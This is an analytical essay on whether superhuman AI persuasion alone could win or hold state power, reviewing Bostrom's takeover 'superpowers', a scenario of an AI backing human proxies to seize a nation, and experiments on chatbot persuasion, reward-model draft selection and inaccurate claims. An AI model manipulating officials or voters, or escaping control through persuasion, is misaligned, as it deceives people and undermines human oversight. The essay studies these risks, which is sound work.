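# Superhuman persuasion as a means of seizing or holding power

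## The claim that persuasion alone could win power

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more effectively than the best human persuaders can. Writers on AI risk have discussed it for over a decade, mostly as one of several abilities that would make an AI system dangerous. Some argue that a system with this ability, and no other exceptional one, could take control of a country or keep control of it on somebody's behalf. Governments depend on soldiers obeying orders, officials signing documents and voters turning out. These writers reason that a system that could persuade enough of those people could use the existing army and would not need its own.

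The best-known version of the idea is "social manipulation", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is one of six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, alongside intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary from an online reading group on the book, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it favours. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system that could only beat every living orator one at a time would not qualify.

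Bostrom did not quite claim that persuasion would be enough, though. In the same chapter's takeover story, the AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, perhaps acquires whichever superpowers it still lacks, hides its plan, and only then acts. Persuasion might come early in that story, but the AI soon relies on other abilities too.

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). The post does not mention governments, but the order it predicts matters because there would be little reason to ask what persuasion could do by itself if other superhuman abilities arrived at the same time.

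Two years later, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen he worried that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". He suggested that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade.

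The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is the most direct defence of the strong claim. In its scenario, an AI picks a human proxy, or more realistically several, and helps them take over a nation as Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did, giving more support to whichever proxies make progress. The author doesn't expect this to happen, since quicker routes probably exist, but takes history as proof that it is possible. The essay also includes a friend's objection that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", so rivals compete away any easy advantage, and that people, unlike software, notice strange events and push back. The author replies that revolutions happen anyway, and that an AI could make up for a lack of luck by waiting, as Lenin did when he failed for years before a war gave him an opening.

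The historical cases are weaker support for this claim than they look. Bonaparte was a general with troops, Hitler had a paramilitary force, and Lenin had armed workers and mutinous soldiers. Persuasion helped to gather those forces, but none of the three men took power by persuasion alone. The portfolio of proxies has another problem, because every failed proxy is a warning to everybody else. Kokotajlo (2020) took a much milder view in *Persuasion Tools*, expecting slow progress, improving defences, and some, but not massive, deterioration in how societies reason together.

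### Three claims under one name

"AI can out-persuade humans" could mean that AI is more persuasive than ordinary people, that it is more persuasive than the best human persuaders, or that it has near-unlimited powers of manipulation, the ability to make almost anyone believe or do almost anything. "Superhuman" properly refers to the second meaning, and a claim of superhuman persuasion should always specify the task and the opponent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of superhuman persuasion in typed conversations with paid survey participants, against champion debaters and professional canvassers. The evidence so far is nowhere close to showing near-unlimited manipulation.

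OpenAI once included a very similar scale in company policy. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking dangerous abilities in its models, graded persuasion from low to critical. A "medium" model is as persuasive as typical human content, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random person. A "high" model is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", presumably someone like a national political leader, and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI described only this last level as a weapon for controlling nation-states.

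The same document explains that OpenAI defined the levels by the kind of human persuasion a model could make nearly free. A model no more convincing than the average person would still resemble a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce, which some political campaigns would want. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to rules on model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

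The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* proposes a test for a level of persuasive ability somewhere in the wide range between beating a champion debater and controlling almost anyone. A person is told that they are about to talk to an AI, that it can produce convincing fake images and video, and that it may be trying to manipulate them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than other sources of information for at least the next few days.

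The essay gives reasons both for and against the possibility of near-unlimited manipulation. People with certain brain injuries or neurological conditions believe that impostors have replaced their family, so a human mind can evidently hold a conviction against overwhelming evidence. But inducing a belief of the persuader's choosing looks much harder than producing one of these delusions. Human ancestors also lived among manipulators, and evolution should have closed off most of the easy ways for an untrusted stranger to take control of somebody. Deliberate attempts such as MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, had little success. These objections weigh heavily against near-unlimited manipulation but very little against an AI that wins arguments by a modest margin.

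### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what somebody believes, says or does by communicating with them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, uses the word in roughly this way. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons. Coercion changes what people do through force or threats, and can leave their beliefs unchanged.

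Suppose a colonel keeps her regiment in barracks on the night of a coup. A lawyer may have convinced her, with sound reasons, that the order to defend the palace was illegal. Somebody may have manipulated her with a faked recording of the president resigning, or threatened her children. The plotters get the same result each time, but only the threat requires somebody who could carry it out. A persuader with no force behind it can still bluff, but a bluff is a kind of deception and stops working when the colonel stops believing it.

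Much of what people call persuasion is trade. *levels of superpersuasion* points out that human persuaders often get what they want by giving people something they want in return, and that intelligence alone cannot supply money, status or exciting company. An AI could promise a colonel a government ministry, but the colonel would know that it could not deliver one until its side had won.

### What "alone" rules out

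Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats persuasion as one of several abilities that could help a small group seize a state, alongside weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The main routes to power it describes don't rely on persuasion alone. They depend on autonomous weapons that a small group builds in private, military robots that it hacks, or an AI workforce that replaces soldiers and officials and obeys one person.

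A standalone persuader is an AI with no weapons, hacking ability or robot workforce. People still carry the weapons and run the ministries, so the AI can use either only by persuading those people. It is reasonable to allow the AI ordinary competence in other things, such as the planning ability of a decent campaign manager, since a persuader with no idea whom to approach would threaten nobody. The definition covers both an AI that pursues power for itself and one that serves a person who does. Writing about the 2026 experiments in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark emphasized the owners, saying that if AI can out-persuade people, "those who control AI can change society".

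Seizing power means taking control of a state from the people who have it, through an election, a coup or the slow capture of institutions. Holding power means keeping that control against elections, courts, protest and revolt. A ruler is entrenched once these can no longer easily reverse that control. A plotter may need people to stay persuaded for only one night, but has to persuade them while a government with its own police and broadcasters is still in power. A ruler controls the broadcasters and can repeat a message for years, but needs people to keep cooperating. Forethought notes that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and its main fear is that AI will remove this dependence by replacing them. A ruler who has only persuasion would still depend on their cooperation.

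### How to read a persuasion experiment

Most measurements of AI persuasion come from randomised experiments. In a simple invented example, a researcher asks 2,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that buses in their city should be free. A computer then splits them at random into two groups of 1,000. One group chats with an AI that argues for free buses, and the other, the control group, chats with an AI about gardening. Afterwards everyone answers the bus question again. Both groups started with an average of 50, and the bus group finishes at 58 and the gardening group at 51.

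The persuasive effect is 58 minus 51, or 7 percentage points. The bus group rose by 8, but the gardeners also rose by 1, perhaps because people drift upwards when they answer a question twice, or because there was a sympathetic news story that morning. Whatever the cause, it presumably moved the bus group as well. Random assignment makes this subtraction fair. With a thousand people in each group, chance spreads the old, the stubborn and the regular bus passengers about evenly, so the conversation is the only systematic difference. The split is never perfectly even, so researchers publish a range around the estimate, usually a 95% confidence interval. If the range here were 5 to 9 points, zero effect would fall well outside it.

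Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Participants rated the proposal again after the conversation.

The 7 points are an average, though they are often misread as the percentage of people persuaded. Everyone in the bus group might have moved by 7 points, or 7 in every 100 might have moved from total opposition to total support while the rest didn't change. Someone who moves from 20 to 27 still opposes free buses, though such a shift is often mistaken for a change of side. Yes-or-no outcomes are easier to interpret. If 54% of the bus group sign a petition and 50% of the control group do, the conversation added four signatures per hundred people.

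"Superhuman" also describes a persuader's skill relative to humans, so a superhuman persuader may still change people's views very little. If the best canvasser in the country shifts people's views by 2 points and an AI shifts them by 3, the AI is superhuman at that task even though its effect is small.

### From one conversation to a state

An experiment also skips most of politics. Its participants have agreed to take part, they are getting money for it, and they stay to the end of the conversation. Nobody can assume any of this about a random voter, let alone a general. To get from a conversation to control of a country, a persuader has to pass through a chain of quantities:

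people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts × share that leads to action − people whom rivals move the other way

The result has to be at least the number of people needed. The "effect per conversation" in this formula has to be the net share of people who change sides, not an average shift on an agreement scale.

In another example with invented numbers, a party needs 50,000 extra votes to win. Its chatbot reaches 10 million adults, and 5% of them, or 500,000 people, have a proper conversation with it. The chatbot persuades 8% of those people, or 40,000. Half of them, 20,000, still hold their new view on election day, and three quarters of these, 15,000, vote. A rival's chatbot moves 5,000 votes the other way. The party's net gain is 10,000 votes, 40,000 fewer than it needed, so it loses.

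If the party had a perfect persuader, one that converts everyone who talks to it, the party would gain 182,500 votes with the other figures unchanged and win easily. But if only 0.5% of the adults talked to it, instead of 5%, it would have just 50,000 conversations. Even if every conversion lasted and every convert voted, the party would gain 45,000 votes after its rival's efforts and lose again. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the total, and no amount of skill in conversation makes up for people who never have one. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this point about their own results, noting that exposure tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, and that long, attentive text conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

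The chain is a rough tool. Its links affect one another, since the people willing to argue with a political chatbot may be the ones most open to it, or the ones who already agree. Converts may persuade their neighbours, and a second conversation can renew the fading effect of the first. The number of people who must be persuaded also varies widely, from perhaps a dozen officers in a capital city to fifty thousand voters in a close election, and it can fall during the event if people start to think that one side will win.

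The argument that persuasion alone could win power also assumes that someone has already built a system that is extraordinarily persuasive but unremarkable at everything else.

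## Whether persuasion can be built as a narrow skill

Some skills don't require general ability. A chess program can beat every living human without being able to do anything else, even play draughts. Running a company seems to require general ability, because it draws on nearly everything a person knows. A system that can persuade but do little else is plausible only if persuasion is more like chess. Two systems from before the current generation of chatbots help show how closely persuasion resembles chess.

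IBM's Project Debater, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2021, competed against people in formal debates. Given a motion, it searched a large archive of newspaper articles for relevant claims and evidence, arranged them into a short speech, and then answered its opponent's speech. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that early systems could not match the rhetorical performance of the professional debaters they faced. Project Debater had some breadth, since it could argue about subjects that were new to it. But somebody had to supply the motion, the audience and the order of speaking, and the system could not decide whom to persuade or what to ask them for.

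Meta's CICERO (2022) plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, make and break promises, and then all reveal their moves at once. Its planning engine uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what the other players will do and choose a plan. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan. The language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Meta trained it on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

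CICERO's success at Diplomacy does not prove that a small specialist system can persuade people. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an analysis of its play, concludes that CICERO wins most of its games without having mastered communication and persuasion, where humans were still ahead. Its advantage therefore probably came from its planning engine, which could be so good because Diplomacy has a small board, fixed rules and tens of thousands of recorded games. A parliament does not offer those conditions, so the engine could not be used there.

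### How much size matters

Developers now start with a language model that can already talk about almost anything and try to make it more persuasive. The largest study of how to do this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. The researchers ran three experiments in Britain with 19 language models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Each model argued for one side of an issue in chats that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers measured its effect against a control group.

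To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models, which anyone can download, the same ordinary training in conversation. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved people by about 1 percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. The effect was 3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 5 for one with 8 billion, and nearly 9 for one with 405 billion. Across all the models without special persuasion training, each tenfold increase in compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) came with an extra 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1.

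This pattern did not clearly hold among models that companies had refined in their own, mostly undisclosed ways. The estimate for those models was only 0.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the interval included zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o provides the clearest comparison, because the researchers tested two versions that are probably the same size. The August 2024 version moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two versions raised persuasion by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

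Making a model larger stops helping even sooner when the model can send only one message. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 25,982 American adults and compared 200-word messages from 24 models with messages written by people. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best commercial models of the time and the human writers. The best-fitting curve predicts that a model ten times the assumed size of the largest ones would gain less than 1 point in persuasiveness.

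Larger models may have been more persuasive only because they were better at completing the basic task. The researchers scored the messages on whether they were in legible English, stayed on the topic and argued for the correct side. Models that averaged two out of three or less persuaded nobody, while the best models always got full marks. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. They had not designed the experiment to test this explanation, so it could be wrong. But if it is right, a model mostly just needs enough general ability to write a coherent case, and being much more capable than that doesn't make its messages much more persuasive. In conversation, extra ability seems to keep helping at larger model sizes, since the open models in the *Science* experiments kept improving well beyond 13 billion parameters.

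### Training a model to persuade

The *Science* experiments also tested post-training, which is further training of a finished model to give it a particular behaviour or skill. In the simplest method, the researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.3 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

The method that worked used a reward model, a second model that scores the persuading model's draft replies. Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations, cut each one off at every turn, and trained the reward model to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In the later experiments, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies to each participant message, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

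If somebody objects that free buses would fill up with teenagers, one draft might quote passenger numbers from a city that has tried them, another might tell a story about a lonely pensioner, and a third might ask what the person has against teenagers. The persuader does not need to predict which will work, because the reward model, trained on how thousands of other conversations ended, can score the drafts.

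The table shows the persuasive effect, in percentage points, of some of the models with and without this selection.

| Model | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

The small Llama model became 51% more persuasive and matched the older GPT-4o. In the press release *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, by Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), Hackenburg presented this as evidence that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. If so, anyone with a decent laptop could run a highly persuasive model without any safeguards that big companies put on their own models.

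However, the full system still depended on a large proprietary model. The small model wrote drafts of each reply, and the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, picked the best one during the conversation. A smaller reward model might work nearly as well, but this result can't show that it would.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) came closer to building a small model specialised in persuasion. They trained a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward was higher the further a listener moved towards the position the model was arguing for. The model became considerably more persuasive, including to listeners it had not practised on, and reached a level comparable to large models. But all of the listeners were language models too. When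 45 people reviewed transcripts, the simulated listeners' changes of mind mostly looked reasonable to them. That is some reassurance about the simulation, but it does not show that the model can change people's minds.

Specialised training also did much less for models that were already good. In the *Science* experiments, the reward model added an average of 0.6 points for commercial models, compared with 2.3 for open ones. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform drafts, which gives the reward model less to choose between. They also think a better version could do more, because theirs only compared drafts written under the same instructions. So far, specialised training has mainly brought weak persuaders up to a level that good general models reach without it. It has not yet produced a specialist that far outperforms general models, as chess programs did.

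### Claims, true and false

Instructions mattered almost as much as training. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. These included instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or practise "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know. It produced an average effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a bare instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction. They may still work for human persuaders, since participants may not have wanted a chatbot to listen to them sympathetically.

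Tailoring the argument to the individual helped surprisingly little, adding 0.4 points on average. Some of the models were given a participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in the later experiments some were also given details such as age, education and party. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found no detectable benefit from having GPT-4 tailor single messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

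In the much larger *Science* experiments, customising also added little, but interaction did increase persuasion. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. None of these experiments shows what a model could do with years of somebody's private messages, because the models knew only a few facts about each person.

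The successful conditions all had high claim density, the number of checkable factual claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in one conversation. "Bus use rose by a third" counts as a claim, while "everyone deserves to get around" does not. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts raised its number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25. The reward model also led the open models to make more claims, even though it was trained for persuasion, without any instruction to favour facts. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

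This is still partly a correlation, since an instruction to use facts changes more about a conversation than the number of facts in it. Hackenburg and colleagues strengthened the case with their 2026 experiments, in which the same relationship held among human persuaders and the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when slowed to human writing speed. They offer three possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little by itself, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the position is strong.

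The extra claims were less reliable. In the *Science* experiments, a language model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. The newer version was about 13 points less accurate than the older one, and using the reward model on the open models lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to persuade most had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had started out opposed. Models in these conversations made 22.5 claims on average, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

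The evidence suggests that lying does not make a model more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to keep producing new ones plausibly runs out of facts it can state reliably and continues with ones it gets wrong more often. These errors also carry almost no penalty. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

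Claim density counts against the comparison with chess, because a model that had only persuasive skill would quickly run out of claims to make. To produce 25 relevant claims about any one of 707 issues, a model needs some knowledge of healthcare, defence, housing, immigration and many other subjects. It doesn't need expert knowledge of any of them, and it can evidently persuade people despite being wrong quite often.

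### What a conversation leaves out

The small Llama model was therefore already a general system before anyone trained it to persuade, unlike a narrow system such as a chess program. It had been trained on roughly 15 trillion words and fragments of words and could discuss almost any subject. Persuasion training added 3 points to the persuasiveness that this general training had made possible. The systems that beat champion debaters in 2026 were also general-purpose commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and were instructed to argue from information.

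Despite this objection, persuasion can still be a narrow skill in a weaker sense. The advantage in these conversations seems to come from broad but ordinary knowledge and extremely fast writing, neither of which requires a system to be brilliant at science, strategy or hacking. A model could plausibly be the world's best persuader in typed conversation with willing strangers and still be mediocre at most other things that matter for taking power.

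Persuading someone in a ten-minute chat is a small part of winning power. The AI models in these experiments were given an issue, a side to argue and a listener whom the researchers had found and paid. A plotter has to arrange all of that. If a plotter needs a colonel to keep her regiment in barracks on the night of a coup, somebody first has to work out that her regiment is the one that matters, and that the regiment across town is too far away to intervene. They also have to know that she resents her general, that she will want to hear that two other colonels have already agreed, and that if they approach her in March the secret will be out by April. Even a perfect argument will achieve nothing if the persuader makes it to the wrong colonel, and it could get the persuader's human allies arrested.

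These abilities are also much harder to train. The reward model could learn because every conversation produced a score within minutes and the researchers could collect tens of thousands of them. A campaign for power produces one result after months or years, and nobody can run it again with a different opening. The same problem arises within a single long conversation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, point out that the final outcome gives very little information about which of the persuader's messages made the difference, and that realistic simulated listeners are hard to build. They estimate the simulated listener's beliefs after every turn from the numerical outputs of the model that plays it, which isn't possible with a real person such as a colonel.

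CICERO shows that engineers can sometimes build planning as a narrow skill as well. But it learned to plan in Diplomacy, a game with seven players, one map and fixed rules. There are far fewer coups to learn from than there are Diplomacy games on the web, and people who have written about coups often disagree about why they succeeded. Planning for politics probably has to come from general knowledge of people and institutions, and a system with enough of that knowledge would be useful for much besides politics.

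Humans could supply the missing planning themselves. A political party already employs people who know which districts are close and when to spend its money, and a junta presumably knows its own colonels. For them, an AI that is exceptional only at choosing what to say next to somebody who is already listening would be enough. That skill looks separable in a way that choosing whom to approach, when, and with what aim does not. An AI that wanted power for itself would have to make those choices well too, and if it could, persuasion would no longer be its only exceptional ability.

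## How far one conversation moves opinions and votes

Persuasion experiments use willing, paid listeners, so the effects they measure are probably close to the most the tested systems could achieve in one conversation with an ordinary person. These effects range from about 2 points for a famous presidential candidate to about 15 points for a ballot question on psychedelic drugs.

### Three elections and a ballot question

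The best-known experiments on elections are by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and explained why. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. The chatbot had the person's answers and could search the web. They exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about six minutes according to Bailey and Torres (2025). The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki).

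In all three election experiments, the researchers compared people who had talked to one side's AI with people who had talked to the other side's. None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot, so the table shows gaps between two groups that the AIs had pushed in opposite directions.

| Election | People | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Same gap when the AI avoided facts | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
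|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish chatbots each moved people's ratings about 5 points from where they had started. The shift of 10 points on average that Smithsonian Magazine reported is the difference between the two groups.

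A journal referee objected in the *Peer Review File* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a partisan moves from 100 to 98. Stated voting intentions also shifted, which partly answers the objection. After talking to the pro-Harris AI, about 2 more people in every 100 said they would vote for Harris, and after talking to the pro-Trump AI, between 1 and 2 more said they would vote for Trump. The American chatbots also raised their own candidate's supporters' stated chances of voting at all by about 2 points, mostly among the minority who had not already put their chances at 100. In Canada the researchers found no clear effect on turnout, and in Poland only Trzaskowski's supporters became more inclined to vote.

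In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some of the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, which removed more than half of the effect in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland. The chatbot told to argue for Nawrocki without facts even moved his own supporters 3 points towards Trzaskowski. The claims did not have to be accurate, though. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims in every country. In Canada and Poland, these chatbots moved people about as far as their more accurate rivals did.

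The largest shifts came from a smaller experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked to an AI arguing for legalisation finished 15 points more supportive than those who talked to a control AI. Only 99 people took part in that comparison, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters who heard the case against moved by about 6 points. Among people with less extreme views, those who heard the case for legalisation finished 23 points more supportive than those who heard the case against.

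### What campaigns achieve

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Much of the evidence on adverts comes from a 2020 paper by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, which covers 59 randomised experiments and concludes that the effects are small whatever the context, message, sender or audience. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects eight numbers in the paper but does not change its conclusions.

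In Bailey and Torres's study, each AI added 2 points or less to its candidate's stated vote across all the American participants. That is perhaps twice the effect of an advert, but the conversation took six minutes of a person's attention, compared with about thirty seconds for an advert. Bailey and Torres also report that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of adverts from the 2016 and 2020 elections. This comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because likely Trump voters had the most room to move towards Harris, while the advertising average covers everybody.

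Real campaigns persuade people less than adverts shown in surveys do. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact with American voters and found that the average effect on candidate choice was zero. They then ran nine more experiments, and the average was zero again. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online adverts that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found a very small effect on the Democratic share of the vote, measured by precinct.

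A 2-point shift in a survey is compatible with no shift in the field. Survey respondents answer minutes after seeing the message, while participants in a field experiment may answer weeks later, after hearing from everybody else. A Mother Jones article on Kalla and Broockman's work reports that adverts a few months before an election do seem to move people, but that the effect is gone by election day. No field experiment has yet tested Lin and colleagues' chatbots this way, so we can't assume their 2-point effect would last.

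The zero effect has an important exception. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in a race to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. That gain came entirely from better choice of voters, and it is larger than any the American chatbots achieved through what they said.

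### Why a famous candidate is harder to move

Suppose, very crudely, that a person's rating of something is the average of all their impressions of it. A voter has 200 impressions of Trump, averaging 20 out of 100, and a chatbot adds 10 new ones worth 80 each. The average rises to just under 23. If the same voter has only 20 impressions of psychedelic drugs, also averaging 20, the same 10 additions raise it to 40. These numbers are invented and nobody really thinks like this, but with any sensible way of combining old and new information, a new argument counts for less when somebody already knows more.

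Lin and colleagues' data fit this explanation. A statistical model based mostly on people's starting preference accounts for 94% of the variation in their final preference in the United States, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. Americans already had firm opinions of Trump, and a chatbot could tell them little that was new. Conversations about policy also had roughly twice the effect of those about character, perhaps because voters know less about a candidate's tax plans than about whether they like the candidate.

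Party loyalty works in the same direction. According to Mother Jones, Kalla and Broockman explain their finding of zero effect by saying that party labels now outweigh everything else in a general election. A ballot question about psychedelic drugs has no party label.

Fame and party may not explain all of the difference between countries. The Canadian and Polish experiments came later and used a different mix of models, and all of their conversations were about policy. The American gap rises from 2.9 to nearly 4 points when only policy conversations are included, which is still far below 10.

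This is discouraging for somebody who wants power, because the contests that decide who governs are usually the ones voters have already heard the most about. A persuader would find it easier to change opinions about an obscure regulation, a referendum on a technical subject or an unknown candidate.

### Debaters, canvassers and the AI

None of these election experiments included a human persuader talking to voters under the same conditions, so they cannot show whether an AI is superhuman. Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to test this. Across four studies, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were chatting with a human or a machine. In the first three studies, each conversation was about one of ten British policy proposals and typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the persuasive effect relative to a non-political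 chat.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | about three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | about 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
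| AI (first two studies) | an instruction to argue from information | 13.9 |

The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and rewarded them for doing well. The tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers offered cash prizes of up to £1,000, and also paid the debaters and tournament winners more for each conversation the closer they came to the AI's performance.

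The AI led the elite debaters by between 4.6 and 6.0 points, depending on which studies the researchers pooled to estimate the AI's effect, and it led on all ten issues. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after typing with the AI for a quarter of an hour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. But the debaters had picked the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, so they probably tended to choose questions on which people are willing to change their minds.

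A coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point. After the coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

No human persuader stood far above the rest, either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two studies, and the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Coached champions were only about 5 points more persuasive than random members of the public, and the AI was roughly 4 points more persuasive than the champions. The AI was therefore superhuman at persuasion in typed conversations about British policy, compared with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its lead extended to charitable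 donations and was still just detectable months later. Politicians, salespeople and negotiators did not take part, and might do better.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply, and they adjusted its instructions every day until its messages averaged roughly the length of a debater's.

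The slowed AI did about as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points, and because assignment was random, the restriction must have caused that gap. The AI's lead over the debaters therefore depended on how much it could write and how quickly, and when limited to the same number of words, it showed no special insight into what changes people's minds.

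The test cannot separate the effect of length from that of speed, because the researchers restricted both together. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and people's ratings suggest that this missing information mattered most. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much. They also found the slowed AI more human.

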